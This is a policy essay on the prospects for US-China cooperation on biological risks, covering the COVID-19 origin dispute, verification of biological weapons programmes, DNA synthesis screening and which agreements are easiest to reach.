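COVID-19 should have given the powers a strong reason to cooperate, but they have spent years arguing over who caused it. In 2021 a joint team from the WHO and China judged a laboratory leak extremely unlikely. The WHO's director-general called this conclusion premature, and China then rejected plans for a second study that would have audited laboratories in Wuhan. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one. That April the Chinese government published a paper in which it suggested the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States.

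Public evidence has not settled the question. The lasting damage to the bargain comes from what each government learned. China saw that sharing information could lead to blame and demands for compensation, and the United States saw that an investigation depends on the host country's permission. In a future outbreak, China may fear that any admission would be used against it, while the United States may treat silence as proof of guilt. An agreement to exchange samples and patient records before discussing responsibility could help, but it would be hard to keep once people started dying.

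### Defence that looks like attack

A government that wants a vaccine against a weapon has to learn how that weapon might work, and a rival may mistake this research for preparation for an attack. Cross and Carus think that a large military programme would be easier to recognise, because it needs special units, training and equipment.

Intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated rivals' biological weapons programmes. During the Second World War the Allies overestimated how advanced German biological weapons were, and built their own partly for that reason. They seem to have had no idea how large the Japanese programme was. In its April 2025 compliance report, the American government said that North Korea had an offensive programme and that some Chinese activities raised concerns. China and Russia accuse the United States of hiding weapons work in laboratories it has supported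 abroad. In November 2022 Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate such laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

More spending on biodefence could alarm a rival even if all the money went on vaccines. Protection that works against many diseases, such as better ventilation or masks, should cause less alarm, because a government can develop it without studying how to make a pathogen more dangerous. It would still help an attacker protect its own people, but if other countries copied it, every country would be a less attractive target.

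### The easiest place to start, or the hardest?

Optimists think biology is the natural place to begin because rivals face a common threat. Thomas Greminger, the director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes in the GCSP piece that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. He counts infectious disease among the dangers that hostile states have tackled together. ChinaTalk recommends putting screening on the agenda of the US-China AI talks because it is narrow and cheap, and neither country has a strong reason to oppose it.

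Pessimists can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have never agreed on a way to verify it. Biotechnology is also among the hardest technologies to limit under Vaynman and Volpe's scheme. O'Hanlon hopes that "societal verification" of leading scientists' activities and AI searches for signs of illicit work could partly make up for the lack of inspectors, but warns that governments could abuse such monitoring. Societal verification would also depend on scientists feeling free to speak, and the closure of the Shanghai laboratory suggests that scientists in China may not.

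The two sides are mostly discussing different bargains. ChinaTalk distinguishes contingent cooperation, in which each side limits itself only if the other does, from demonstrated cooperation, in which each takes a step it wants to take anyway and lets the other see it. A ban on state weapons programmes is contingent, because a government that complies while its rival cheats may be worse off. Screening private buyers is demonstrated cooperation. If China did nothing, American screening would protect Americans less well, but China would gain no military advantage, so Washington could start screening without any inspections.

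The optimists are right about that group of measures. Agreement looks easiest on mirror life, because nobody has to give anything up, and next easiest on screening, because most of the industry already does it. Outbreak reporting is harder because a government that reports honestly suffers first. Restraint on defensive research is hardest, and the pessimists' argument about verification still holds there.

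The easy measures also do little about the danger from states. A government with its own laboratories doesn't need to order DNA from a company, so even perfect screening would not have stopped a programme like Biopreparat. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, a screening agreement between the United States and China would be shallow, because neither would have to give up anything it values. It could still save many lives if the most likely culprit were a small group or a careless laboratory.

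The gap matters more if states want these weapons. Cross and Carus see little reason to expect new science to start a biological arms race. They think COVID-19 probably made governments warier of releasing anything contagious, because it showed how unpredictably a disease can spread. Their argument is weaker for a weapon that spared the attacker's own population. If AI and biotechnology ever made such a weapon look feasible, states would have more to gain from cheating, and the great powers would need the verification they have failed to agree on for half a century.
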